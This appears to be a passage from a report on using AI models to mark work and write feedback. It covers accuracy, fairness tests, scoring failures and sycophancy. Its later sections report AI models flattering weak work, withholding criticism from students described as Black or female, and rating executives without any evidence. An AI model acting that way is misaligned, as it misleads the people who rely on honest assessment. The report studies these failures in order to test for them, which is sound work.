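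More evidence weakens this pull towards the average. If she had got 30% right over four pages, the best estimate would be about 32, and over all ten pages it would be exactly 30. The pull also lowers high scores. GPT-5-mini's line rates a worker who got 80% on one page at only 62, and if she is excellent, she has good reason to object. The fair response is to look at more of her work before deciding her pay. Her feedback should report the 80% as her result and the 62 as an estimate.

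When a bonus was at stake, human raters raised their ratings by nearly ten points, while the LLM's ratings didn't change. Without a bonus, the average human rating was almost exactly right, but individual raters who saw the same result gave very different ratings. Allowing for how misleading each page was, GPT-5-mini's error was 8.9 points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one. Its ratings came close to the best estimate anyone could make from one page.

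This was close to an ideal case for a machine, because every answer was right or wrong and the prompt included the average. An employer with data this clean could get the same result from a simple spreadsheet formula. Even so, vague labels distorted the ratings. On the scale with "meets expectations" in the middle, GPT-5-mini gave 56.5% of workers the middle rating because it had no rule for how many correct images that rating required. When it placed workers in fifths instead, the leniency and centrality disappeared.

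### Evidence for each score

An AI should quote the passage that supports each score before giving the score. LLMs write text in order, so a quotation that comes afterwards can only justify a score the AI has already given.

Feedback needs to include exact quotations from the work and their locations, as well as reasons, so that a person can check it. The prompt in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (Liu, Simion and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4 and a small Llama model for feedback, reasoning and suggestions on each criterion, but not for quotations. Without them, reasoning such as "the structure could be tighter" is hard to check because it sounds sensible about almost any report.

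LLMs can also invent evidence, for example by quoting a sentence the student never wrote or attributing the caller's rude remark to the agent. Software can search the work for each quotation and reject the score if the words aren't there. It should also check who was speaking. A person still has to catch real quotations that don't support the score. Some faults leave nothing to quote, as when an essay never considers an objection to its argument. Then the AI can list the paragraphs where an objection might have appeared, for the marker to check. Rilke and Sliwka, Corsi and colleagues, and Kucia and colleagues all collected scores without quotations, so their results don't show how often models invent evidence.

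Sometimes the AI scores work that it never received. The prompts about chief executives contained only each person's name and company, with no accounts, share prices or decisions from 2024. GPT-5-mini had only its training data to draw on, but it still returned ratings. The same can happen by accident when an attachment fails to open, a tool skips the charts in a report, or a long document is cut off halfway.

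The system should record which files it received and how long they were, and compare that with what the person submitted. Before launch, someone should test it with a blank page and with half an essay to see what comes back. The AI should also be able to give no score. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), a study of conversations about conflict resolution and project management, both the human experts and the LLM could decline to score a skill. Without that option, someone who never had a chance to show a skill may get a score of 1, the same as someone who showed it badly.

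### Rating in batches and supplying a distribution

Rating five applications together made GPT-5-mini more accurate, probably because it could compare them. But a person's score may then depend on whose work is in the same batch, since an average report could look weak beside four excellent ones. An employer can reduce this problem by rating each piece in several random batches and having a person review it if its score changes much. Everyone in a batch should have done the same kind of work. The results for chief executives suggest that batching helps little when the AI has no evidence to compare.

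Telling an AI how scores are usually distributed can also help, but not with every model. When Corsi and colleagues supplied each university's usual spread of grades, the average error fell by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.4 became no more accurate. Its marks were already too low on average, and they dropped by almost another mark. Adding an instruction not to bunch marks in the middle improved none of the models and made Claude slightly less accurate.

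Forcing the rater to give out fixed shares of each rating is unfair to small teams. Suppose a company wants a fifth of its staff at each level, and a manager has five people. Even if the company had assigned people to teams at random, only about 4% of such teams would contain exactly one person from each fifth, and about a third would contain nobody from the bottom fifth. On a strong team, the manager would have to give the lowest rating to someone who would be average or better elsewhere in the company.

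Rilke and Sliwka asked for each executive's place among all S&P 500 chief executives, which avoids this problem in principle. An employer can similarly compare each person's work with a large set of scored work from the same kind of job. If all five people on a team do well in that comparison, all five should get high ratings.

### Human markers as the yardstick

Most essays and appraisals have no answer key, so the usual test is whether the AI agrees with trained people. But trained people also disagree with each other. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reports research suggesting that many thousands of children could have passed this English school exam if senior examiners had graded them. So an AI that disagrees with one marker may be no worse than a second human marker.

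Simple percentages of agreement can mislead. If two managers each rate a random 80% of staff as "meets expectations" and the rest as "below", they will agree about 68% of the time. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Quadratic weighted kappa, a version for ordered scales, counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. Test developers generally accept values above 0.70 and regard those above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026).

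Experts often fall short of that on subjective work. In the study of workplace conversations, two experts reached an unweighted kappa of only 0.45 to 0.64 even after several rounds of training, and the LLM agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.5 may be respectable for judging how someone handled a conflict, but it would be alarmingly low for grading an arithmetic test.

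Corsi and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence on marking. In March 2026 they had their three models mark 761 undergraduate assignments from three UK universities. They kept about a fifth of these for choosing prompts and tested the models on the rest. This table gives the best result that any single model achieved at each university:

| University | Correlation with human ranking | Same degree class as the human mark |
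|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.67 | 62% |
| Nottingham | 0.46 | 57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 | 37% |

In an older study of compulsory psychology units, the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The models were within that range at Cambridge and just below it at the other two universities. This comparison is rough because each of the 761 assignments had only one agreed human mark, so the researchers couldn't measure how much markers at these universities disagree. No model was best at all three universities. GPT-5.4 ranked the Cambridge work most accurately and the Manchester work least accurately.

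All three models had a strong tendency towards centrality. Averaged across models and universities, the errors were:

| Human mark out of 100 | AI mark compared with human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 or above (a first-class mark) | 11.9 too low |

When human markers scored one assignment ten points higher than another, the AI marks typically differed by only about three. The models also gave higher marks for complex sentences, which made no detectable difference to the human marks. A student could get a higher AI mark by writing more elaborately without arguing any better, and this preference might affect some groups of students more than others.

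The AI marks in this study were slightly too low on average. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that another study found the opposite. The two results needn't conflict, because a rater that keeps its marks close to the middle of the scale will seem generous to a weak class and harsh to a strong one.

Asking a second AI to confirm the mark is a poor substitute for a second marker. The three models tested by Corsi and colleagues all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, whereas independent errors would have matched on only 19%. Combining their marks did not reliably improve on the best single model. Running the same model again doesn't help much either, since each model gave nearly the same marks every time.

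*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three LLMs and three examiners scored 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The LLMs agreed with each other more than the examiners did (an average kappa of 0.71 against 0.47). Most of the gap came from three answers on a point the regulations didn't cover. On the other 12, the two panels were about equally consistent. The examiners' disagreement was useful because it showed that this point had no settled answer.

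An organisation testing its own system could have two trained people independently score about 100 pieces of work, including plenty of very weak and very strong ones. They shouldn't see the AI's scores or know whether their own scores affect anyone's pay. If they know pay is at stake, they may add points out of sympathy, as the raters in the typing experiment did, and make accurate AI scores look harsh. The organisation can then check whether the AI agrees with each person as closely as the two people agree with each other, and examine the errors at each level of the scale.

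### Correcting the scores

A consistent error is easy to fix. Claude's marks were too low overall, and Corsi and colleagues reduced its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7 by adding 3.9 to each one. Kucia and colleagues found that the models they tested often scored grammar and similar traits too harshly, and that a very small set of human-marked essays was often enough to detect this. Detecting errors in scoring content and organisation usually took much larger samples.

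Centrality is harder to correct. Stretching Claude's marks until they were as spread out as the human ones raised its average error to 7.6, because it magnified Claude's mistakes along with its correct judgments. If an AI can barely tell two essays apart, moving their marks further apart adds no information. Part of this centrality may be the same pull towards the average that made sense in the typing experiment, since a rater who can't tell good work from bad makes smaller errors by staying near the middle. But marks made that way are a poor basis for deciding who fails or who gets a first.

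If the result matters, a person should mark all the work, at least until the AI has passed a local test at both ends of the scale. Checking only the very low and very high AI marks could easily miss an essay that deserves 45 but gets 57. Newer models may do better, but each one needs its own test. A correction also applies only to the model, prompt and type of work it was based on, so the organisation should repeat the comparison whenever one of them changes.

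### Marking failures

In summer 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state exam didn't match their essays. A district official re-read three of them. Two were off by one or two points, and the third had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved a 6. About 1,400 of the state's 750,000 AI-scored essays had wrong scores, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state blamed a temporary technical issue, and its contractor rescored the affected essays.

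The state already had people score 10% of the essays as a check. If it chose them at random, about 140 of the wrongly scored essays should have been among them. It isn't clear why the check didn't catch the problem, but 140 errors among 75,000 essays would hardly change an average agreement figure. Someone has to look at every large gap between the human and AI scores, however rare. The state's other safeguard, a period in which schools could question preliminary results, did catch the problem.

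Texas shows how hard it is to estimate an error rate from complaints. The state scores most written exam answers with an automated engine, which officials say is not generative AI. In spring 2026, schools asked for 64,489 reading scores to be checked, and human rescoring raised more than 13,300 of them (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). That is about a fifth of the requests but less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading exams (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026, *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading*). The true error rate could be well above 0.5%, because schools asked for only some answers to be rescored, but it is probably below a fifth, because they presumably chose the ones that looked wrong.

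The engine had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people had given 42%. People review only about a quarter of the exam scores, so they account for more than their share of the corrections. This may be because they get the harder answers, but there is no reason in these figures to assume that a human score is correct.

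## Testing whether different people get the same feedback

An AI can match human markers well on average and still treat some people worse than others. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an LLM that scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model performed well on new essay questions, but among writers of similar proficiency, its scores were systematically higher or lower depending on their first language. The study couldn't determine whether the model was biased or the essays really differed, because that would have required finer human scores or a second human rating.

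A counterfactual test avoids this problem by running the same work through the system twice, changing only one detail about the person. If a call passes when the agent is named "John" and fails when the agent is named "Emily", the quality of the call can't be the reason.

### Running the test

1. Choose a few hundred pieces of real work, including plenty of borderline cases, because those are the ones where a small bias changes the result.

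2. Pick one detail that shouldn't matter and change nothing else. This is harder than it sounds. To illustrate a test for gender, one study changed "Michael" to "Priya", which also changes the agent's apparent ethnicity.

3. Run both versions several times with the same model, prompt and settings, starting a new session each time.

4. Run the original version against itself, to see how often the result changes by chance.

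5. Compare the scores, and record which version did better in each pair.

6. Give the comments to readers who don't know which version they came from. They should count the substantive criticisms and check whether the comments name the most serious fault and give a specific next step.

Suppose an employer tests 200 calls. The pass-or-fail result changes in 14 of them when the name is changed, and in 8 when the call is reassessed with the same name. The six extra reversals could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 calls and the same rates, the figures would be 70 and 40, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

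The direction of the reversals matters too. If 35 of the 70 favour John and 35 favour Emily, the system is unreliable but neither name has an advantage. If 50 favour John and 20 favour Emily, Emily loses 30 more calls than John in every thousand.

A useful second control is to swap "John" for "Mark". A model that always gives the same answer to identical text may still change its answer on borderline cases after any edit. If swapping in "Mark" causes as many reversals as swapping in "Emily", gender is probably not the cause.

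### Eighteen models and 3,000 calls

The largest test on workplace feedback is *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), by Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar of Observe.AI, which sells software to contact centres. They had 18 LLMs answer yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real calls, such as whether the contact centre agent resolved the issue, and write coaching notes with scores from 0 to 100. Then they changed details about the agent, the background information or the agent's style of speech.

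They used two measures. The counterfactual flip rate is the share of pairs in which the yes-or-no judgment reverses:

flip rate = pairs with different answers ÷ all pairs

The mean absolute score difference is the average size of the change in a score, ignoring its direction. If three pairs differ by +6, −6 and 0 points, the result is 4.

Averaged over all the kinds of change, the flip rate ran from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. That is 54 to 130 reversals per 1,000 judgments. If the changed detail really is irrelevant, at least one of the two answers in each reversed pair must be wrong. This table gives the average across the 18 models for some of the changes:

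| What changed | Reversals per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat runs) | 38 |
| Agent's name, to suggest another ethnicity | 60 |
| Agent's name and pronouns, to suggest another gender | 68 |
| How politely the agent spoke | 69 |
| Agent's past scores | 90 |
| Customer's status, such as "VIP" | 96 |
| Agent's name and speech, to suggest another ethnicity | 97 |
| Earlier coaching notes about the agent | 164 |

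The agent's history distorted the scores most. Attaching different coaching notes to the same call changed the score for how much the agent needed to improve by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, and attaching different past scores changed it by 14.9. An agent who has fixed a fault could therefore keep losing marks for it because the AI has read last month's note.

Names had a much smaller effect. Changing only the name to suggest another ethnicity caused about 22 more reversals per 1,000 than changing nothing, and even that may overstate the bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer to identical input but reversed 106 judgments per 1,000 when a detail changed. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call such models consistent but biased. Some of them may instead be sensitive to any edit, which could have been tested by swapping two names that suggest the same ethnicity, such as John and Mark.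 DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent, reversing 90 judgments per 1,000 when nothing had changed and 109 after a change.

The effect of speech is also uncertain, because some edits changed more than the agent's apparent background. To suggest that one agent was White, the software had her say, in a conversation about a scam, that such stories were "a dime a dozen", a remark that a fair supervisor might mark her down for. Human checkers accepted about 98% of the versions with added speech cues as equivalent in meaning, but an edit can preserve the meaning and still make the agent sound less tactful.

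The averages are good evidence that irrelevant information changes the results. But neither measure records the direction of the changes, so an employer can't use them to tell which agents the AI would put at a disadvantage.

### More praise and less to work with

Comments can be unequal even when scores are equal. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars was natural. They had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each comment on passages in every essay in the role of an English teacher.

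The researchers kept the essay the same and added one sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White." Other versions described the student's gender, achievement or motivation, or said that the student had a learning disability or was learning English. The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in the feedback for one description compared with another.

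Feedback for students described as Black contained more words like "great", "powerful" and "perspective", and fewer like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear", than feedback for students described as White. These comments give an idea of the differences:

| Description | Example comment | Compared with | Example comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | "Your personal story is powerful!" | White | "Try to avoid vague statements like this." |
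| Female | "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" | Male | "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." |
| Learning disability | "Great start to your argument!" | No description | "'item' is a vague word choice in this context" |
| Unmotivated | "Interesting start! Let's try to use evidence from the article to support this point." | Motivated | "Your opening statement is strong, but there are some grammatical errors." |

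The researchers chose these comments as illustrations, and the two in each row respond to different sentences. The "unmotivated" student still gets a useful instruction, so a warm tone doesn't always replace criticism. Some comments were plainly stereotyped. For example, GPT-4o told a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. Treating people this way because of who they are thought to be is called feedback withholding. People do it too. Tan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Croft and Schmader in which evaluators who worried about appearing racist held back criticism from minority students.

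Students described as low achievers or English learners got more corrections, but mostly to spelling and grammar. Comments for English learners used words like "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often than comments for students with no description. These students also got less advice on their arguments, even though they weren't being flattered.

To measure the shifts, the researchers took the 20 most distinctive words for each description and calculated what share of the feedback those words made up. For "Black", the share rose from 1.0% with no description to 2.9%. For "English language learner", it rose from 4.9% to 8.7%, and for "female", only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked the words from the same feedback. Describing the student as White also slightly raised the share of the "Black" words, so any mention of race seems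 to prompt some talk of identity.

Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. But a school system that connects an AI to its student records may give the AI those descriptions automatically.

The study's main weakness is that it measured vocabulary. It didn't count how many serious faults each student was told about, and no students revised their essays. It provides strong evidence that feedback was worded differently for different students, but less direct evidence that some students missed out on criticism.

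### Why extra praise can be a disadvantage

Suppose two students each get 60 out of 100 for essays that ignore an obvious objection. The AI tells one to answer the objection and tells the other that her personal story is powerful. An auditor who checks only the scores finds nothing wrong. On the next essay, the first student answers the main objection and gets 68, while the second makes the same mistake and gets 60 again. Their work now differs in quality, partly because of the feedback, and a later auditor might count the gap as evidence that the scores are accurate.

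As with the softened lab report, the harm comes from the missing criticism, not the praise. An evaluator should therefore count criticisms and compliments separately, because an overall rating of how positive the comments sound would combine the two.

Scores can also hide a preference too small to change the final number. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) tested LLMs that reviewed research papers. Some final ratings looked neutral, but "soft" scores, calculated from the probability the model gave each possible rating, favoured authors from prestigious institutions. Such a preference could still decide a borderline case.

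### Do newer models do better?

The four models in *Marked Pedagogies* are old by late 2026. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested some later ones, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 600 real student essays. They used software to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the comments on two versions of an essay.

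In one experiment, the prompt attributed the essay to John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school. Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller DeepSeek model showed no detectable difference. The feedback shifted a little with GPT-5 mini (an effect size of 0.20), more with GPT-4o mini (0.62) and most with Llama 3 8B (1.19), the oldest model and one of the smallest. The result for the first three models is encouraging, but the experiment covered only gender.

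In the other experiment, the researchers swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" for "she" and "cowboys" for "cowgirls". All six models gave measurably different feedback when male words became female, but not when female words became male. Du and colleagues call this contrast surprising but don't explain it. The swapped words often referred to people in the essay rather than to its author, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the models treat girls and boys who write the same thing.

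Distance also doesn't measure which feedback was better. When the researchers read the comments that differed most, they found more suggestions that left the choice to the student ("you could explore...") with male cues, and more orders ("you must...") with female cues. They ran 300 unchanged essays a second time and found little or no difference beyond what chance would produce.

Tests of tutors that hold a conversation need a different design, because a student's replies affect what the tutor does next. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) tests five LLM tutors. It uses the same questions and the same small model as the student in every conversation, so the description of the student can be the only thing that changes for the tutor.

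None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. In the contact-centre test, larger and newer models often did better, but not always. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to its flip rate. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were each right about 79% of the time and had flip rates near 11%, while GPT-5 mini on its low setting was right 81% of the time and had a flip rate of about 6%.

### Bias from the writing itself

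A person's writing style remains after their name is deleted. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers to questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, and tried to keep the content the same. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B then graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

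In maths and programming the changes made little difference. The essays lost this many points on average:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Slang lowered marks more than actual mistakes did, and the pattern was the same in both models. The exact penalties are uncertain because there were only 20 essay questions and a casual rewrite can unintentionally make an argument vaguer. If formal English is part of the assignment, the rubric should give it a separate criterion, so that a student loses marks for informal language only once and can see where.

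The way a manager words a request could also affect the feedback. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with more of the hedges, tag questions and uses of "we" that earlier research associates with women, and one with fewer. Four models, including GPT-4, tended to answer the first style with plainer, less formal text, especially for emails and job applications. Adding a man's or woman's name had no consistent effect. The study didn't include performance feedback, but it suggests that two managers who phrase their requests differently may get different reviews for equally good employees. Giving every manager the same prompt template would reduce that risk.

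### Comparing the remedies

Removing information is the best first step. If the AI scores a call without the coaching notes, the notes can't affect the score. Software can also replace names and pronouns with "the agent" or "the student", but someone should check for leftovers such as email signatures. This won't remove clues in dialect or subject matter, and nobody should rewrite a student's essay about her grandmother to hide where the family comes from.

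Fairness instructions are easy to add but less effective. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues told eight models to treat every transcript as anonymous and to ignore identity, past performance, coaching notes and style. The effect ranged from 3 more reversals per 1,000 judgments to 42 fewer, averaging about 24 fewer. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, the models took points off for style despite two explicit instructions not to. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of AI peer review, cites earlier work in which such instructions often brought only superficial improvements. Fairness instructions are worth including if a new test shows that they help, but telling an AI to ignore a coaching note makes little sense when the employer could leave the note out.

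Auditing real results by group can catch problems that a name swap can't. In the London trial, for example, the scripts were anonymous, but ChatGPT's feedback seemed to help non-white students less. An audit should compare scores, the number of substantive criticisms and the share of comments with a specific next step. It needs enough people in each group and lawful access to data about them.

A gap between groups in an audit is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias. The organisation can ask trained people to score a sample of work from each group without seeing names or AI scores. If they find no gap, the AI is probably at fault. If they find the same gap, the work may really differ, or the scorers may share the AI's bias against a dialect. Having them score two versions of some pieces, each in a different writing style, would help to tell these explanations apart.

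Model developers could also train for consistency. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that standard training methods don't require a model to behave the same way when only demographic details change, and proposes training objectives that do. Most employers and schools can't retrain a model, but they can ask a vendor for its counterfactual test results.

For most organisations, the sensible order is to remove any information the AI doesn't need, run a counterfactual test on what remains, and then audit the live results.

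### Which personal facts the AI should see

One objection is that good teachers and managers adapt their feedback. A beginner needs more explanation than an expert, and an agent may want to know whether she has fixed last month's problem. An AI that knows nothing about the recipient can't help with either. Tan and colleagues partly agree. They think adapting to students may be better than "blindness", as long as the way the AI adapts is explicit and someone is accountable for it.

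Separating scoring and drafting into two requests removes much of the conflict. The first request contains the work, the rubric and any circumstances that affected the work. The second contains the score, the list of faults and a few facts that help explain them. A personal fact is acceptable if it changes how the AI explains the advice or which past advice it refers to, but not the verdict or the serious faults.

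| Fact | For scoring | For drafting comments |
|---|---|---|
| A computer failure during the call | Yes | Yes |
| School year or job level | Only by choosing the right rubric | Yes |
| Last month's coaching notes | No | Yes, once the score is final |
| The student's own goal for this draft | No | Yes |
| The recipient's request for short sentences | No | Yes |
| "Has a learning disability" or "is learning English" | No | No, give the specific need |
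| "Unmotivated" | No | No |
| Race, gender or religion | No | No |

Telling the AI what a student needs works better than giving it a label. "The student is an English language learner" leaves the AI to guess what such students can manage, whereas "Explain grammar terms in plain words, and comment on the argument as fully as you would for anyone else" tells it what to do. If a student is exempt from losing marks for spelling, the school should take spelling out of that student's rubric and doesn't need to tell the AI why.

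Even if a fact about a student seems reasonable to give the AI, its effect on the feedback still needs testing. For example, a school can generate comments on the same essay with and without a request for short sentences, then have a teacher list the faults each set mentions. If only the comments generated without the request mention that the essay lacks a counterargument, the AI has simplified the criticism as well as the language.

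## Stating the quality of the work without flattery

An AI can give a weak answer the right score but write a comment that makes the answer sound decent. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, tested for this using 3,041 answers that 79 students at a Spanish university gave to open-ended computer science questions. Instructors had marked each answer from 0 to 10 and written a comment on it. Three LLMs (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) did the same using the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer.

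The scores agreed fairly well. Each model's scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the instructors', although Qwen was lenient by 1.3 points on average and DeepSeek was harsh by about half a point. The comments agreed much less, especially on the weakest answers, to which instructors had given 0, 1 or 2:

| Comments on the weakest answers | Instructors | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Contained praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |
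| Pointed out a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Suggested an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average tone, from −1 to +1 | −0.07 | +0.17 to +0.26 |

The LLMs mostly listed the expected points missing from an answer rather than identifying misconceptions, which are false beliefs about the subject. A student who has misunderstood a concept can add all the missing points and still misunderstand it. But the instructors also fell short, because they almost never told the weakest students how to improve.

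Zhao and colleagues call the LLMs' tone uniformly positive, which slightly overstates their results. The LLMs' comments on weak answers contained praise less often than their comments overall, 78–87% of which did, and their tone was slightly less positive. But their feedback varied with quality much less than that of the instructors, whose average tone rose from −0.07 for the weakest answers to +0.45 for the best.

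### Three scores that say the same thing

The LLMs also scored each answer separately for coverage, reasoning and terminology. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, so they were closer to one finding than three. With Qwen, the reasoning and terminology scores together predicted about 98% of the variation in the coverage score.

Some overlap between the scores is natural, since students who know a topic well tend to explain it well. The instructors gave only one overall mark, so the study can't show how much of the overlap was real. But a system shouldn't tell a student that terminology is her weak point just because that score came out slightly lower than the others, without quoting a term she misused.

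### How far to trust these results

The three models were small or cheap, and they worked from a single plain prompt with no examples. Zhao and colleagues did not ask them to look for misconceptions. All the answers came from one university and one subject.

The measures were also crude. Software looked for key phrases and treated the word "correctly" as a sign of praise, so it may have counted "you have not correctly explained this" as a compliment, though the researchers did check a sample by hand. Tone was measured with a word list, which can misread technical terms such as "failing test" that may describe a good result. The LLMs' comments were also only 23 to 28 words long, compared with 59 for the instructors', which left little room to explain an error. Still, the gap in misconceptions is probably too wide for these problems to fully explain.

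### Why models flatter people

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell people what pleases them rather than what is accurate. It comes partly from chatbot training, in which developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one.

Suppose 100 people compare a frank comment on a weak essay with a flattering one, and 55 choose the flattering one. Flattery then gets the higher score in training, and a model that learns to maximise that score may end up flattering almost everybody, even though 45 people preferred the frank comment. The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) attributes sycophancy to this kind of training and cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found it in five leading assistants from different developers.

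The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within about a week because it flattered users so much. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers in training, and it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the news report *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*. People give these ratings when they read an answer, so the ratings can't reflect how they feel weeks later if an essay that the chatbot praised gets a poor grade.

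OpenAI's checks before the release are relevant to anyone buying a feedback system. Some expert testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the automated tests and user trials looked fine, and the company went ahead. A follow-up report, *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, quotes OpenAI's admission that the automated tests "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior". According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, OpenAI then decided that behavioural problems should be able to block a launch.

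The effect of sycophancy on performance feedback depends on who the user is. A student who pastes in her own essay is both the user and the recipient, so sycophancy will make the comments too kind. When a manager pastes in irritable notes about an employee, the manager is the user, so a sycophantic model might agree with the notes and produce a review that is too harsh.

That is only a prediction, but an employer can easily test it by submitting the same evidence twice, once with "I think she had a great year" and once with "I think she had a poor year". The AI should report the same facts and assess them the same way both times. If it doesn't, managers should leave their opinion out of the request, or record it separately before they see the AI's version.

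### Measuring excessive praise

Counting compliments isn't enough to detect flattery, because good work deserves some. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore compare the praise a model gives with the praise that the situation warrants:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted (or zero, if the result is negative)

An LLM measures the praise given by labelling each sentence of a response, rating the strength of any praise, and adding up the ratings. "That's correct" gets a low rating and "an exceptionally insightful observation" a high one. The praise warranted depends on how good the contribution is compared with what one would expect from that person. A correct sum warrants some praise for a five-year-old but hardly any for an engineer. The researchers labelled 1,000 real responses as suitably or excessively complimentary, then fitted the exact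 relationship to those judgments.

They then built 13,200 test cases. Each combined an invented user with a message of known quality, such as a right or wrong answer in maths, chemistry or economics, a piece of moral reasoning, or a statement that sounds deep and means very little ("Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena"). Half of the messages ended with the question "What do you think?" These are the shares of responses with excessive praise:

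| Model | Message alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The paper gives overall rates of 12.0% for Claude and 15.1% for GPT-5.4. Claude's figure is the average of its two columns, as it should be, but GPT-5.4's columns average only about 11%. One of the GPT-5.4 figures may therefore be wrong, so the table shouldn't be used to choose between the two models.

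The subject made far more difference than the wording. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry, 1.3% on economics and 41.9% on moral reasoning. The rate on moral reasoning was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to figures Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which Anthropic described as exceptions among the topics it studied.

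Nobody in these studies was asking for an appraisal or a mark. But judging someone's teamwork, or how well an essay argues, is more like moral reasoning than chemistry, because there is no answer key to check a compliment against. Everyone who requests feedback is also more or less asking "What do you think?", and I expect flattery to be worst when the question has no answer key.

The amount of praise also varied too little. The cases that warranted the most praise warranted nearly 200 times as much as those that warranted the least, but GPT-5.4 gave them only about four times as much. Strong performers lose out as well, because a compliment that nearly everyone gets carries no information. The most common excess was calling ordinary work insightful, nuanced or sophisticated. A reviewer can search a batch of comments for those words and check whether each use refers to something in the work.

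Asking another LLM whether a comment is too flattering is a weak check. When GPT-5.4 judged pairs of one excessive and one acceptable response, it ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The new measure matched the researchers' own labels 92% of the time and those of two experienced schoolteachers 84% of the time. The teachers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58) and less with the researchers (0.45), so the line between warm and excessive praise is partly a matter of taste.

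Vennemeyer and colleagues let the amount of praise warranted depend on who the person is. This suits encouragement but not a verdict on the work, so an organisation that borrows the method should change that part. A beginner may deserve more credit for progress, but a report that fails for an expert should also fail for a beginner working to the same rubric. The measure also ignores comments with too little praise, so a system that is unfair to good work could still get a perfect score. None of the four models is among the leading ones of late 2026, so a buyer still has to test the current version.

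### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies have published documents that tell their models to be honest even when honesty is unwelcome. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes an AI that is very helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It asks for tact without dishonesty and treats a deliberately vague answer, given to placate someone, as a failure of honesty. The comment on the lab report was that kind of answer, because it replaced "this does not pass yet" with "a little more detail".

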